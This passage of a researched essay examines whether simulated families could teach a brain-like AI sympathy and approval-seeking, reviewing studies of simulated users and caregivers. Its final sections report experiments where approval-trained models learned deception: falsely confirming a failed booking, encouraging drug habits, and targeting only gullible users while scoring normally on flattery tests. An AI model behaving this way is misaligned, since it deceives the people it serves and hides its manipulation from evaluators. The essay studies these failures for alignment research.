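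Company can matter even when A is high. In an exchange under *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes points out that genes may have their effect through childhood experience. For instance, some people may be innately prone to social trauma and would have been hurt by something in any family. A twin study would also count adults' drift towards a way of living that suits them as genetic, even though this drift depends on having other people to try things out with. An AI that grew up among five similar characters would have fewer ways of life to choose from.

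Twin studies also miss much of what a whole society teaches. If nearly every family in a sample tells its children not to steal, the lesson produces no differences between homes and adds nothing to C. In a simulated world, the designers would have to supply these lessons too.

### What sympathy and approval need from a partner

Byrnes has a hypothesis about how drives and company combine. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) he proposes that a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces both compassion and the wish for approval. He considers the details speculative, and nobody has yet found the circuit. It would work roughly as follows:

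1. Inborn detectors respond to crude signs of another person, such as a face, a voice, a gait or eye contact, and switch on a signal that means "I am thinking of another person".
2. For a fraction of a second, this signal turns the brain's attention away from its own bodily feelings. Any feeling it represents at that moment is part of its picture of the other person.
3. Thought Assessors that have learned to recognise the brain's own pleasure and displeasure respond to that picture, so the steering part receives a signal for how the other person seems to feel.
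4. The steering part turns that signal into reward. Whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy decides whether their pleasure feels good or bad, and bodily arousal, which tracks how much the encounter matters, decides how strongly.

As a rough formula,

*reward = friendliness × arousal × apparent pleasure*

where friendliness is negative for an enemy and apparent pleasure is negative for someone who is suffering. A friend's pain is then unpleasant and an enemy's pain is enjoyable. A person might feel equally friendly towards her neighbour and her boss but react more strongly to the boss's moods, because more depends on them.

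In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes calls the friendly version of this "Sympathy Reward". It makes people want their friends and the people they admire to be happy. "Approval Reward" comes from the same circuit when the other person is thinking about the learner. This is common because some of the detectors' strongest triggers, such as eye contact or someone walking up and saying hello, happen when the other person's attention is on the learner. A friend who is pleased at those moments is usually pleased with the learner.

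A thought alone can trigger a Thought Assessor, so someone who wears baggy jeans because her friends like them can enjoy imagining their reaction even when they aren't there. Byrnes thinks many people do something like this thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing, and that it is the source of pride. He also uses it to explain why people follow norms in private.

An AI would probably need both sympathy and Approval Reward. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues that an AI with only sympathy would want people to feel pleasure whether or not they wanted the life that produced it. For example, it might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward works against this because it leads to respect for other people's preferences and to pride in being honest or helpful.

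The sympathy and approval drives require different things from a partner. For sympathy, the partner must seem like a person, count as a friend, matter to the learner and show feelings, but doesn't have to know that the learner exists, so watching people can be enough. For approval, the partner must also pay attention to the learner, and the partner's feelings and responses must depend on what the learner does. Byrnes would have a brain-like AI watch a lot of video for sympathy and talk to living people for approval.

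### Whether a simulated partner would do

Byrnes's circuit would work the same way whether or not the partner really feels anything. He mentions people who care about the suffering of teddy bears, and Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA. He also notes that people can want a cartoon character to think well of them. If he is right about the circuit, a simulated person with a face, a voice and believable moods could probably trigger both drives.

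Engineers would have more control over an AI's social experience than parents have over a child's. Byrnes expects that ordinary machine learning could detect faces and speech well enough to replace the inborn detectors. Video classifiers could also pick out the people whose approval the AI should want, whereas parents can't choose whom their teenagers admire. However, a text adventure like the simplest of Cannell's simboxes has no faces or voices. Engineers would need another way to signal to the steering part that a line of text came from a person, and the drives might then fail to respond to people the AI met face to face.

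The partner would also have to matter to the AI. Byrnes suggests that people come to count as friends partly because good things happen when they are around, such as getting food when hungry. A simulated mother who only talked might leave an AI unmoved. She would have to control something it wanted for other reasons, such as play, new places or whatever reward its designers had substituted for food.

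Simulated companions could also upset the balance between compassion and the desire for approval. Byrnes suggests that which drive becomes stronger in a person depends on when the circuit usually fires. He imagines a woman who barely reacts to people in the background but reacts strongly when someone makes eye contact. Most of her social rewards come while others are thinking about her, so she learns to want admiration more than she learns to care how people feel. An AI whose companions existed only to talk to it would be in a similar position. To learn compassion, it would probably need to see characters who were not thinking about it and had friends, troubles and conversations of their own.

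Byrnes lists five ways in which sympathy can fail to start, and the same five apply to approval:

- The learner is not paying attention to the other person.
- The learner pays attention but doesn't see the other as a person, perhaps because they seem like an automaton.
- The learner sees the other as an enemy.
- The learner sees the other as unimportant.
- The learner believes that the other feels fine, or approves, when they do not.

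An AI that discovered how its companions worked might start to see them as automata. The drives would not necessarily stop at once. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, which is frightening even if you know the spider can't get out. But he also thinks a learned desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward, and an AI that never stops learning would have plenty of time to lose one.

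People sometimes cause these failures themselves. A friend's suffering is unpleasant, so people are tempted to look away, or to decide that the friend is fine or deserves it. Byrnes suspects that the temptation grows as the distress becomes more overwhelming, much as someone might pick up one piece of litter in a park but walk away from a heap of rubbish. Pasalich and colleagues describe a similar pattern. Some callous children seem to have weak emotional reactions from the start, while others react strongly but have learned to shut off their feelings after abuse, neglect or violence. Developers who filled a simulated world with misery to teach compassion could therefore produce callousness instead. The AI would need to encounter distress that it could do something about, and to receive some comfort itself.

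If the drives did work on simulated people, the AI would come to care about them. Byrnes treats this as one of two possible errors. An AI might spend resources caring for things that have no welfare, or it might be indifferent to humans, as most humans are to bacteria. To avoid both errors, designers who used simulated caregivers would need an AI that extended its concern to living people and at some point stopped extending it to simulated characters. The second step is risky because an AI that learned to dismiss a companion as only a program would have practised reasoning that it could also use to dismiss others.

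Byrnes is also unsure whether approval can keep working without real people, and he presents the question as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that imagined approval is enough for a while, but that people's behavior deteriorates without company, or with unchecked power over others, because they need occasional real experiences of being praised and caught. The optimist replies that pride in being honest can persist even when nobody will find out, and that if people do need occasional contact, engineers might find the mechanism responsible and change it. Byrnes concludes that motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only with the right setup. A simulated partner might supply some of the experience the pessimist has in mind, but only if it could catch the AI in a lie.

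The partner's judgement also matters if its approval is meant to teach honesty, because the partner would have to notice when the AI was lying. Byrnes worries that an AI that wants a particular person's approval will learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, since the person's reaction depends on how the AI comes across, and an AI that is constantly predicting reactions will pick that up easily. He therefore prefers another route, in which the AI dislikes being confused and enjoys understanding things, comes to admire characters who share that interest, and then takes pride in being like them. A companion could help a good deal on that route as a role model, even if it were fictional or easy to fool.

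## Simulated people and how closely they resemble real ones

Most of these ingredients require a partner who reacts more or less as a person would. A simulated person is a character run by a language model, whereas older computer-game characters follow a script. A shopkeeper in such a game has a few dozen prewritten lines and rules for when to use them. He can run at any speed and costs almost nothing to run, but if a child asks him why he looks sad, he can only reply with an unrelated line from his script.

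There are two ways to make a simulated person. A role-played simulator is a general-purpose language model instructed to act as someone, such as the mother of a three-year-old. A record-trained simulator is a model trained further on records of what real people said, so that it continues a conversation as they did. Role-playing is the usual method because it takes only a paragraph of instructions. But companies train these models to be helpful assistants, and that training affects the characters they play. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that role-played characters agree too easily, vary too little, and drift out of character as a conversation goes on.

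### How to build one

The best-known design is in *Generative Agents* (2023), for which Joon Sung Park and colleagues let 25 role-played characters live in a small virtual town for two simulated days. A caregiver built along the same lines would work roughly like this:

1. The designers write a persona, which is a description of who she is, what she is like and what she wants for the child.
2. At each moment, the simulation tells the model in words what she can see and hear. For example, the child is on the kitchen floor, there is a broken cup, and the child is crying.
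3. The program adds this to a dated log of everything she has experienced. The log soon becomes too long to read in full, so the program picks out a few entries. Park's team scored each entry by how recent it was, how important the model had judged it to be, and how closely it related to the present scene.
4. From time to time, the model reads recent entries and writes down a general conclusion, perhaps that the child is afraid of loud noises. This goes into the log too.
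5. The program gives the model the persona, the chosen memories and the present scene, and asks what she does next. Other software turns the answer into speech, a facial expression or a movement, and the child reacts.

Park's characters were too polite and agreeable, a fault that recurs in later tests. One, who was planning a party, accepted almost every suggestion from her guests and in time adopted their interests. A married couple talked to each other with stiff formality.

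### Byrnes's two objections

In a 2022 discussion with the reader who had suggested the loving-family simulator, Byrnes gave two reasons to doubt that simulated characters could stand in for a family. The first, which he called a chicken-and-egg problem, was that designers would have to capture human values before they could make a program respond from them as a parent does. If they could do that, they would hardly need to give the AI an upbringing.

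His other objection is that designers might program the characters poorly. He imagined an AI toddler that is rewarded for helping the characters reach their goals and penalized for getting in their way, so that it is already helpful when it first meets people. He thought this was "not crazy", but he worried that the toddler would learn weird lessons from badly made characters and that these lessons would not carry over to humans.

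This was before the release of ChatGPT, and language models have since weakened the first objection considerably. Although nobody has written down everything a decent mother values, a model trained on human writing can predict fairly well what she would say when her son breaks a cup and blames the dog. A simulated caregiver needs only that prediction. The caregiver can also meet a lower standard than the AI she raises, because she only has to behave well in a nursery and the AI will have abilities and temptations that no parent has faced. A model could therefore be good enough to simulate the caregiver without being safe enough to do the AI's job.

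The objection still has some force, because people write about family quarrels and crises but rarely record the small exchanges of an ordinary afternoon. Writers have also described many cruel and negligent parents, and a language model can imitate them as well as it can imitate good ones. The designers therefore still have to decide what a good parent is and specify the persona accordingly.

No record exists of how a parent should answer a child who has no body, or who remembers being in ten places at once. The model would have to extrapolate, and designers could check the result only by asking people. Byrnes has pointed out that language models and human brains work quite differently even when their text looks similar, so good imitation in familiar situations is weak evidence of good imitation in unfamiliar ones.

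The rest of the chicken-and-egg problem is mostly about how well the characters are made. Researchers have begun to measure this, but mainly with simulated customers.

### Simulated customers and real ones

The largest comparison is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It uses τ-bench, a standard test in which a language model normally plays a customer and an AI agent handles the customer's requests to an airline or an online shop. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in 165 tasks, with three people for each task. They then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks, always with the same agent.

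They scored each model from 0 to 100 on six measures and took the average. Four of the measures compare behaviour, such as how often customers are polite or give their details without being asked. For each habit, the similarity is

*similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)*

where M is the model's rate and H is the human rate. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people were polite in 15.3%, which gives a similarity of 48. The fifth measure is whether the agent succeeds about as often with simulated customers as with real ones, and the sixth is whether the model rates the service as people do.

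Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The table also includes UserLM-8B, a small simulator trained on records.

| Measure | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of speech | 87.4 | 45.1 | 30.8 |
| Amount of information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 50.8 |
| Asking for and giving clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 56.8 |
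| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the service | 97.4 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| Average | 92.7 | 76.0 | 62.0 |

Style accounts for about two-fifths of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people, which is somewhat reassuring because a companion that differed from people only in style, such as by speaking in complete sentences, might do little harm. The good score for reactions to errors is less reassuring than it looks because it is based on counting words like "frustrated" and "unacceptable" in all of a customer's turns, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

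When people played the customer, about 29% of their turns were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking, and the human customer wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised for not knowing which booking it wanted, then told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different trip. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in as many as 77.8% with simulated customers.

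The models also rated agents too generously. When GPT-5.1 rated conversations that people had also rated, its average score on a three-point question about whether the agent seemed human was 1.11 points higher, which is more than half the distance from "no" to "yes". It also gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, so the inflation was in its ratings of how pleasant the encounter had been. Replacing the customer's opinion with a fixed rule worked no better, since people thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic check counted as failures.

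More capable models did not reliably resemble people more closely, except among OpenAI's GPT models. So waiting for better models may not be enough to get more realistic simulated people.

### Better instructions and real records

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini more difficult by giving it a persona with instructions to reveal things gradually, push back and show frustration. In a trial on 50 tasks, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. It became less polite, as people are, but it also expressed twice as much uncertainty as people did and less emotion than before. *AutoSim* (2026) describes a similar limit for simulated users of a search system. Rewriting the instructions changed surface statistics such as message length, but a classifier could still easily tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

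Training on records has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues' comparison included four models specially trained to act as users or talk like people. None of the four scored above 67.2, and some switched roles and introduced themselves as customer-service agents. But these were small models that followed the role instructions poorly, so their scores are weak evidence of what training on records could do for a large model.

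*ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. People shopped for clothes with an AI assistant, unaware that it had two versions, one helpful and one designed to misunderstand them. A role-played simulator stayed polite and patient with the bad assistant. A simulator trained only on people's conversations with the good assistant showed noticeably more frustration with the bad one. It had apparently learned something about how people react, beyond what they said in those conversations. A classifier still recognised nearly all the simulated conversations, partly by their flawless grammar.

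*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) improves on role-playing by using software to search for the instructions. A program writes personas and compares the resulting conversations with real ones, then a language model rewrites the program to produce better personas. This repeats over many rounds. Judges who didn't know who had written the conversations took these simulated customers for human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulator. Some of the successful instructions were mundane, such as typing in lowercase or leaving the order number out of the first message.

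However, simulated people can pass for human without behaving much like real people. In a test on general chatbot conversations from the same work, a classifier gave both the improved characters and real users an average probability of 0.99 of being human. But the characters' average similarity on the four behavioural measures was only 49.7, compared with 81.4 for people.

Older simulated users tended not to object, but some newer ones push back more often than real users do. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, measured how often users push back after a chatbot challenges or endorses their opinion. Real users did so after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. Claude Opus 5.5, playing the user, pushed back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements. The study's main simulator, a GPT-6 model called Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of each.

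Luna mostly reacted to factual mistakes. When the chatbot endorsed the user's opinion, Luna objected 16% of the time if the opinion was correct and 58% of the time if it was wrong, even though Luna was supposed to hold that opinion itself. In one conversation, the chatbot agreed with a user who had argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole. The real user then repeated the argument, whereas Luna explained what was wrong with it. Other language models judged both the reactions and whether the opinions were correct, so the exact rates are uncertain. Huang did not test whether simulators object to bad behaviour. A simulated parent with Luna's habits might correct a child's factual mistakes but ignore how she treats her brother.

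### Whose behaviour they imitate

A simulated person with no stated background still resembles some people more than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, gave 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. They measured the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, averaged over six levels of difficulty. A smaller gap for a group means that the simulated customers were a better guide to that group.

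Among Americans, the gap was 11.7 percentage points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation. Among people under 35, for whom there were figures from every country, the gaps were:

| Group, aged 18 to 34 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard American English | 13.0 |
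| Kenya | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 17.6 |
| India | 18.9 |
| African American Vernacular English | 18.9 |

The gap is in task outcomes, so it doesn't directly show whose speech the simulator resembled. The simulated customers didn't speak like any of the groups, though. They used polite phrases in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with real people and 45 with simulated customers. The customer was at fault in 62.2% of the failures with real people, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated customers. The rate was higher for people because they misunderstood instructions or followed only part of them.

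Giving each simulated character a different persona does not guarantee that they will behave differently. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that language models tend to act as an "average persona". They reviewed 21 studies that used language models to simulate groups of people. Fewer than half checked how much the simulated people differed from one another, and most of those that did found less variety than among real people. In a number-guessing game, GPT-4 favoured the same popular numbers as people but chose the less popular ones far less often than people did. A simulated village of a hundred inhabitants might therefore contain only a few distinct characters.

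### Imitating the parents of young children

Liu and Fourtassi (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction*, ran tests much closer to the proposed use, based on 40 recorded conversations between caregivers and children aged two to five. In one test, GPT-4o and Llama 3 answered a child's remark as the caregiver, or a caregiver's remark as the child. In the other, two copies of the same model talked freely, one as the caregiver and one as the child. The models were given brief instructions, either alone or with three real exchanges as examples.

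The models came fairly close to real caregivers in their choice of words and the length and complexity of their sentences, especially after seeing the examples. They did worse at conversation. Their replies were too similar in meaning to what the child had just said and varied too little over the whole conversation. Both faults appeared with each model, with and without examples, and in both tests. The imitation generally got worse in free conversation. Liu and Fourtassi also trained a small, older model directly on recorded conversations, and it became erratic and repetitive in conversations longer than one turn.

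A later study of text written by GPT-4 found the same excessive agreement between turns. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (Bunzeck and Padovani, 2026) compared thousands of invented conversations with recordings of real ones. In stretches of about 200 words, real toddlers and their caregivers took 57.5 turns on average, compared with 15.7 for invented two-year-olds and their caregivers. Fragments, such as hesitations and unfinished sentences, made up between 31% and 46% of real utterances, but less than 5% of utterances in the invented conversations for ages five and up. Bunzeck and Padovani report that a small model in a pilot study came close to the real statistics after moderate training on real dialogues, so the mismatch may be fairly easy to fix.

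The excessive agreement may matter more than the tidy sentences. Always staying on a child's subject is responsive, but real caregivers also change the subject, mishear and raise their own concerns, which is how a child learns that other people have other things on their minds. Neither study examined whether the caregiver's replies were kind or sensible, which matters more for an upbringing than their length.

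### From short conversations to years of care

In the tests with customers, the simulated person wanted something and the AI agent supplied it. A simulated caregiver would instead do most of the looking after, which is closer to what language models learned to do as assistants. The endless patience that makes them unrealistic customers might make them better parents. Language models may therefore do better as parents than the customer tests suggest. The tests may be a fairer guide to how they would do as playmates, neighbours or anyone else with wants of their own.

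The tests are also short. Participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study were expected to finish four tasks in under 40 minutes, so a typical conversation lasted about ten minutes. They would not meet the agent again, and they had nothing real at stake because they were acting too. A caregiver, by contrast, has to remember promises, notice that a child has been quieter than usual this week, and stay recognisably the same person for years.

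Memory would be a serious difficulty. An hour of conversation is about 12,000 tokens, so at an hour a day, a model that could read a million tokens at once would reach its limit in less than three months. Twenty years of conversation would be about 87 million tokens. Once past the limit, the caregiver would depend on notes and on a program that picked the right ones. Byrnes also mentions in *Two paths forward* that language models lose track of things in long texts, so trouble might begin before the limit. Forgetting a promise would matter more here than in customer service, because a child might reasonably conclude that promises do not count for much.

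None of these studies had a simulated person look after someone who was upset, and none followed the same pair for months. Their results are good evidence of how particular language models behave, but only weak evidence of whether such a model could raise anyone.

### What the faults might cost a learner

If the same habits carried over to an upbringing, they would affect some of the ingredients of social experience more than others.

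| Ingredient | What the tests found | What the AI might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent response | Replies follow the other speaker's last remark too closely | Misunderstandings, and practice in clearing them up |
| Comfort in distress | No direct evidence | Unknown |
| Correction and its reasons | Many simulators rarely object, and some newer ones object mainly to factual mistakes | Objections to how it treats others |
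| Give-and-take between equals | Role-played customers tend to stay patient and give way | Partners who hold out for what they want |
| Models to admire and imitate | Characters vary less than people do | A range of lives to choose from |
| Approval that can be won or lost | Ratings of how an encounter felt are too high | A good opinion that it could lose |

Designers could reduce some of these drawbacks by using different simulators for different roles. A patient role-played model might suit a grandmother, while a model trained on records, which can simulate losing patience, might suit a child competing for the swing. The gap in comfort is harder to address, because the evidence from children is strongest there and nobody has measured how well a simulated person provides comfort.

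The AI would also have to learn to recognise distress in others, and the tests give some support to Byrnes's worry about weird lessons. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the simulated customer said, "Ugh, can't anything go right?" The human customer with the wrong booking just repeated two words. An AI that had grown up among characters who put their frustration into full sentences might take a real person's curt reply to mean that nothing was wrong. It would then feel no sympathy because it mistakenly believed the other person felt fine, which is one of the reasons on Byrnes's list.

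## What artificial learners pick up from simulated partners

A learner might ignore the faults of a simulated partner, much as children who watch cartoons do not expect people to survive a fall from a cliff. To test this, researchers have to train a learner with the partner and then see how it behaves with people. Nobody has done this with a childlike learner and a simulated family, and the closest experiment used chat assistants.

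### One assistant, different practice partners

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of a small AI assistant, each with a different simulated user but otherwise in the same way. The simulated user had a goal, such as making a text more concise, which the assistant had to work out from the conversation. After at most five exchanges, two other language models scored the assistant's replies, and the training strengthened whatever had led to high scores.

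One practice partner was a role-played simulator. Another, a record-trained simulator, was the same model trained on what real users had typed to chatbots. Afterwards, 283 people each worked on a piece of writing, such as a blog post or a personal statement. They saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better one each time.

| Comparison | Choices won by the first assistant | Margin of error (95%) |
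|---|---|---|
| Practised with role-played user, against no practice | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Practised with record-trained user, against no practice | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Practised with record-trained user, against practised with role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Practice with the role-played user raised the assistant's score in conversations with that same simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but as far as people could tell, the assistant had not improved.

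The researchers also tested each assistant with the other's training partner. With the record-trained user, the assistant that had practised with it scored 82.5 and the other scored 72.9. With the role-played user, the two scored almost the same (88.7 and 88.5). Practice with the more realistic partner had therefore prepared an assistant for either one. The builders of a simulated upbringing could run a similar check by introducing the AI to characters run by a simulator that wasn't used in its upbringing. This would be much cheaper than recruiting people, but it would miss any fault that all the simulators shared.

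Suh and colleagues think the role-played user failed because it was too predictable. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed, which creates many situations that a cooperative simulator never produces. An assistant trained without those situations doesn't learn how to handle them. Some game-playing agents have the same problem when they are first paired with human partners. In a related comparison, the gap between assistants grew as conversations with the record-trained user got longer, which is a bad sign for an upbringing that would last for years.

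The researchers also tested whether a larger role-played simulator would fix this. They used WildBench, a set of about a thousand real conversations in which an assistant writes the next reply and is scored against a checklist. They also used their best role-played user, which had random traits such as impatience. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each assistant won against the version with no practice.

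| Model behind the simulated user | Role-played | Record-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | not tested | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 61.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 60.0% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | not tested | 75.0% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 63.3% | not tested |

The differences among the role-played users are small enough to be chance, but the largest record-trained user was clearly better than the two smaller ones. The likely reason is that a more capable model told to act as a user writes more fluently, but the role-played users were already fluent enough. Training on records teaches a model to predict the message a real user wrote next, and larger models came closer to it. If the same is true of caregivers, better language models will make better simulated parents only when there are enough records of real parents to train them on.

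The choice of partner mattered most for open-ended tasks. In creative writing, the assistant that had practised with the record-trained user met 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist than the one that had practised with the basic role-played user. There was no reliable difference in mathematics or coding. Unlike the answer to a sum, a good story depends on what the other person wants, and so does most of what a child learns about treating people well.

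These results give some support to Byrnes's worry that lessons from badly made characters would not carry over to humans, but they don't show that the lessons would be harmful. The assistant that practised with the role-played user was no worse with people than before, and it did slightly better on WildBench.

### Language models as caregivers

Researchers have also had a language model act as caregiver or teacher to a much smaller model that is still learning language. These experiments look more like an upbringing, but they tested the learner's language and knowledge, not its values or whether it cared about anyone.

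Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, used an untrained model as the student and a fully trained model of the same design as the teacher. A lesson had four steps:

1. Both models receive the first five tokens of a sentence.
2. The student tries to finish the sentence, and the teacher finishes it too, as a demonstration.
3. Another model reads each version and estimates how much training a model typically needs before it writes like that.
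4. The program rewards each version according to how advanced it is for the student's age, and the student learns from both.

Age here means the number of training steps the student has had. The reward is

*reward = log(typical age for this text / student's actual age)*

so a sentence that earns praise early in training earns a penalty later on, as baby talk might from an older child. Between lessons, the student learned from ordinary text by predicting the next token.

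With this teaching, the student reached a set level of skill with common words after about 130 training steps on one collection of text, compared with 870 for a model that only read. The student took about 400 steps when it saw demonstrations but made no attempts, and about 790 when it made attempts but saw no demonstrations. By the end of training, however, the models that only read had caught up. When the researchers stopped the teacher from using 40 words, the student learned those words more slowly, although it eventually picked them up from its reading and its own attempts.

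Ma and colleagues warn against applying these results to children. For a simulated upbringing, the words the teacher left out may matter more than the speed. The student had a large body of human writing to make up for them, but an AI in a closed world would have none unless its designers supplied it.

Language models can also teach facts. In *AI Pedagogy* (Patania, Annese and colleagues, 2025), one copy of GPT-4o taught another about invented alien species, and the learner then played Twenty Questions about them. In the game, learners needed an average of 5.2 questions after an organised explanation and 5.3 after an explanation with time for their own questions. A copy that had the full list of facts in its instructions needed 7. Learners that had to find everything out by asking needed 12.8, which suggests that a simulated teacher should not wait for questions. The lessons stayed in the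 learner's notes and did not change the connections in its network, so they are a poor model of lasting learning.

In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) found that a small model improved more with real children's replies than with artificial ones. They trained the model on recorded conversations between caregivers and children, then trained it further to prefer a child's reply that fit the conversation over a random one. The fitting replies came from real children in one version and from a larger language model in the other. On real exchanges the model had not seen, its accuracy rose from 64.3% to 68.4% with the real replies and to only 64.9% with the artificial ones. The real replies had an advantage, though, because they came from the same recordings as the test.

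Padovani and colleagues also tried rewarding the small model when its replies resembled a larger model's or when a larger model rated them highly. None of these four rewards improved its accuracy on the same test. The rating model was told to mark down very short answers, even though real children often answer in a word or two. This may not be why that version did worst, but a designer could easily make a similar mistake when writing a caregiver's persona.

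Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, based their rewards on how real caregivers react to children. For each of four kinds of reaction, they trained a program to predict from a child's remark whether a caregiver would react that way. They then used its predictions to reward a small language model's sentences. The table shows, in percentage points, how each reward changed the share of grammatical sentences from models first trained on one million or ten million words.

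| Caregiver's reaction | Example | One million words | Ten million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuses the child's sentence pattern | A mother answers "I eat" with "Mommy eats too" | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Shows whether the child made sense | A father says "okay" or "huh?" | +3.3 | +2.4 |
| Shows delight | A grandmother says "that's amazing!" | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Stays close to the child's meaning | A mother replies about the dog her son has just mentioned | −9.2 | −6.1 |

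The 2.4-point gain could be due to chance. None of the rewards reliably improved results on standard tests where a model has to recognise which of two sentences is correct, so the models may have changed how they talked without learning new grammar.

The two negative results are the most interesting. Liu and colleagues suggest that caregivers often respond to a child's garbled sentence by repeating it correctly. The mistake prompts a reply that stays close to the child's meaning, so a learner that seeks such replies will make more mistakes. Delight led to longer sentences, which leave more room for errors. In both cases, the reward strengthened whatever tended to prompt the reaction, whether or not a caregiver would have wanted more of it. A father who can't help laughing when his toddler swears will probably hear more swearing for the same reason.

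### When a learner exploits its partner

In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the simulated users only kept the conversation going, and separate judges supplied the reward. A brain-like AI's simulated companions would have a larger role, because its innate drives would turn their apparent pleasure into reward, giving it a reason to discover what pleases them. A learner exploits a simulated partner when it finds behaviour that earns reward from the simulation but would harm a real person in the partner's place.

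An artificial learner can influence a partner without exploiting them. In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) built an agent with a simulated body that could deteriorate and die. The agent learned which ways of speaking made a partner more willing to protect it, and adjusted them to particular partners. A baby's crying has much the same effect on caregivers, and people don't regard it as exploitation.

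In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training on a simulated audience's approval leads to deception. They had two language models write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts for 20 simulated people. The audience compared two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and the model trained on the one most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each message. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false claims and other harmful content.

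The best-known result is that sales rose by 6.3% while deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%. Both figures are for the Llama model, but they come from different training methods:

| Training of the Llama model | Comparisons won against the untrained version | Deceptive pitches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 2.28% |
| On preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| On preferred pitches and the audience's thoughts | 55.9% | 2.60% |

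The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches in a thousand. The other model, Qwen, became more deceptive with almost no gain in sales, so deception probably wasn't what won its customers over. Some changes were much larger. The proportion of Qwen's social media posts with false claims rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, although Llama's fell. Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, method and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful, but most of the effects were small.

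An older experiment produced much worse behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on approval or disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip but the booking system failed. The user couldn't see this and tended to react badly to being told, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users described a harmful temptation, such as drugs, to a chatbot therapist and approved when it encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them.

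The researchers then made only 2% of the therapist's users respond well to encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and to encourage only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. If an AI learned about people in the same way, two gullible characters in a simulated village of a hundred might be enough to teach it to look for gullible people, and its makers might be reassured by how it treated the other 98.

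Williams and colleagues designed these users to approve of harmful advice, so the experiment shows what a learner does when such partners exist, but not how common they are. But the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and an AI that learned continually for twenty lived years would have far more opportunity to find its companions' weaknesses.

### Faults of simulation and faults of approval

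Only some of this behaviour would disappear if the partners were real. To tell which, one can ask whether a real person who knew only what the simulated partner knew would have reacted the same way. If a real person would have reacted differently, the problem is a flaw in the simulation, and a more realistic partner should help. If the reaction would have been the same, the problem comes from rewarding approval, and a perfect imitation of a person would have the same weakness.

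| What the learner did | How a real person might react | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented a detail about a product | Many would believe it, but some would check or return the product | Partners who can find out the truth |
| Said that a failed booking had gone through | With pleasure, until they got to the airport | Partners who live with the consequences |
| Encouraged a drug habit | With approval, in a few cases | Rewards that do not depend only on approval |

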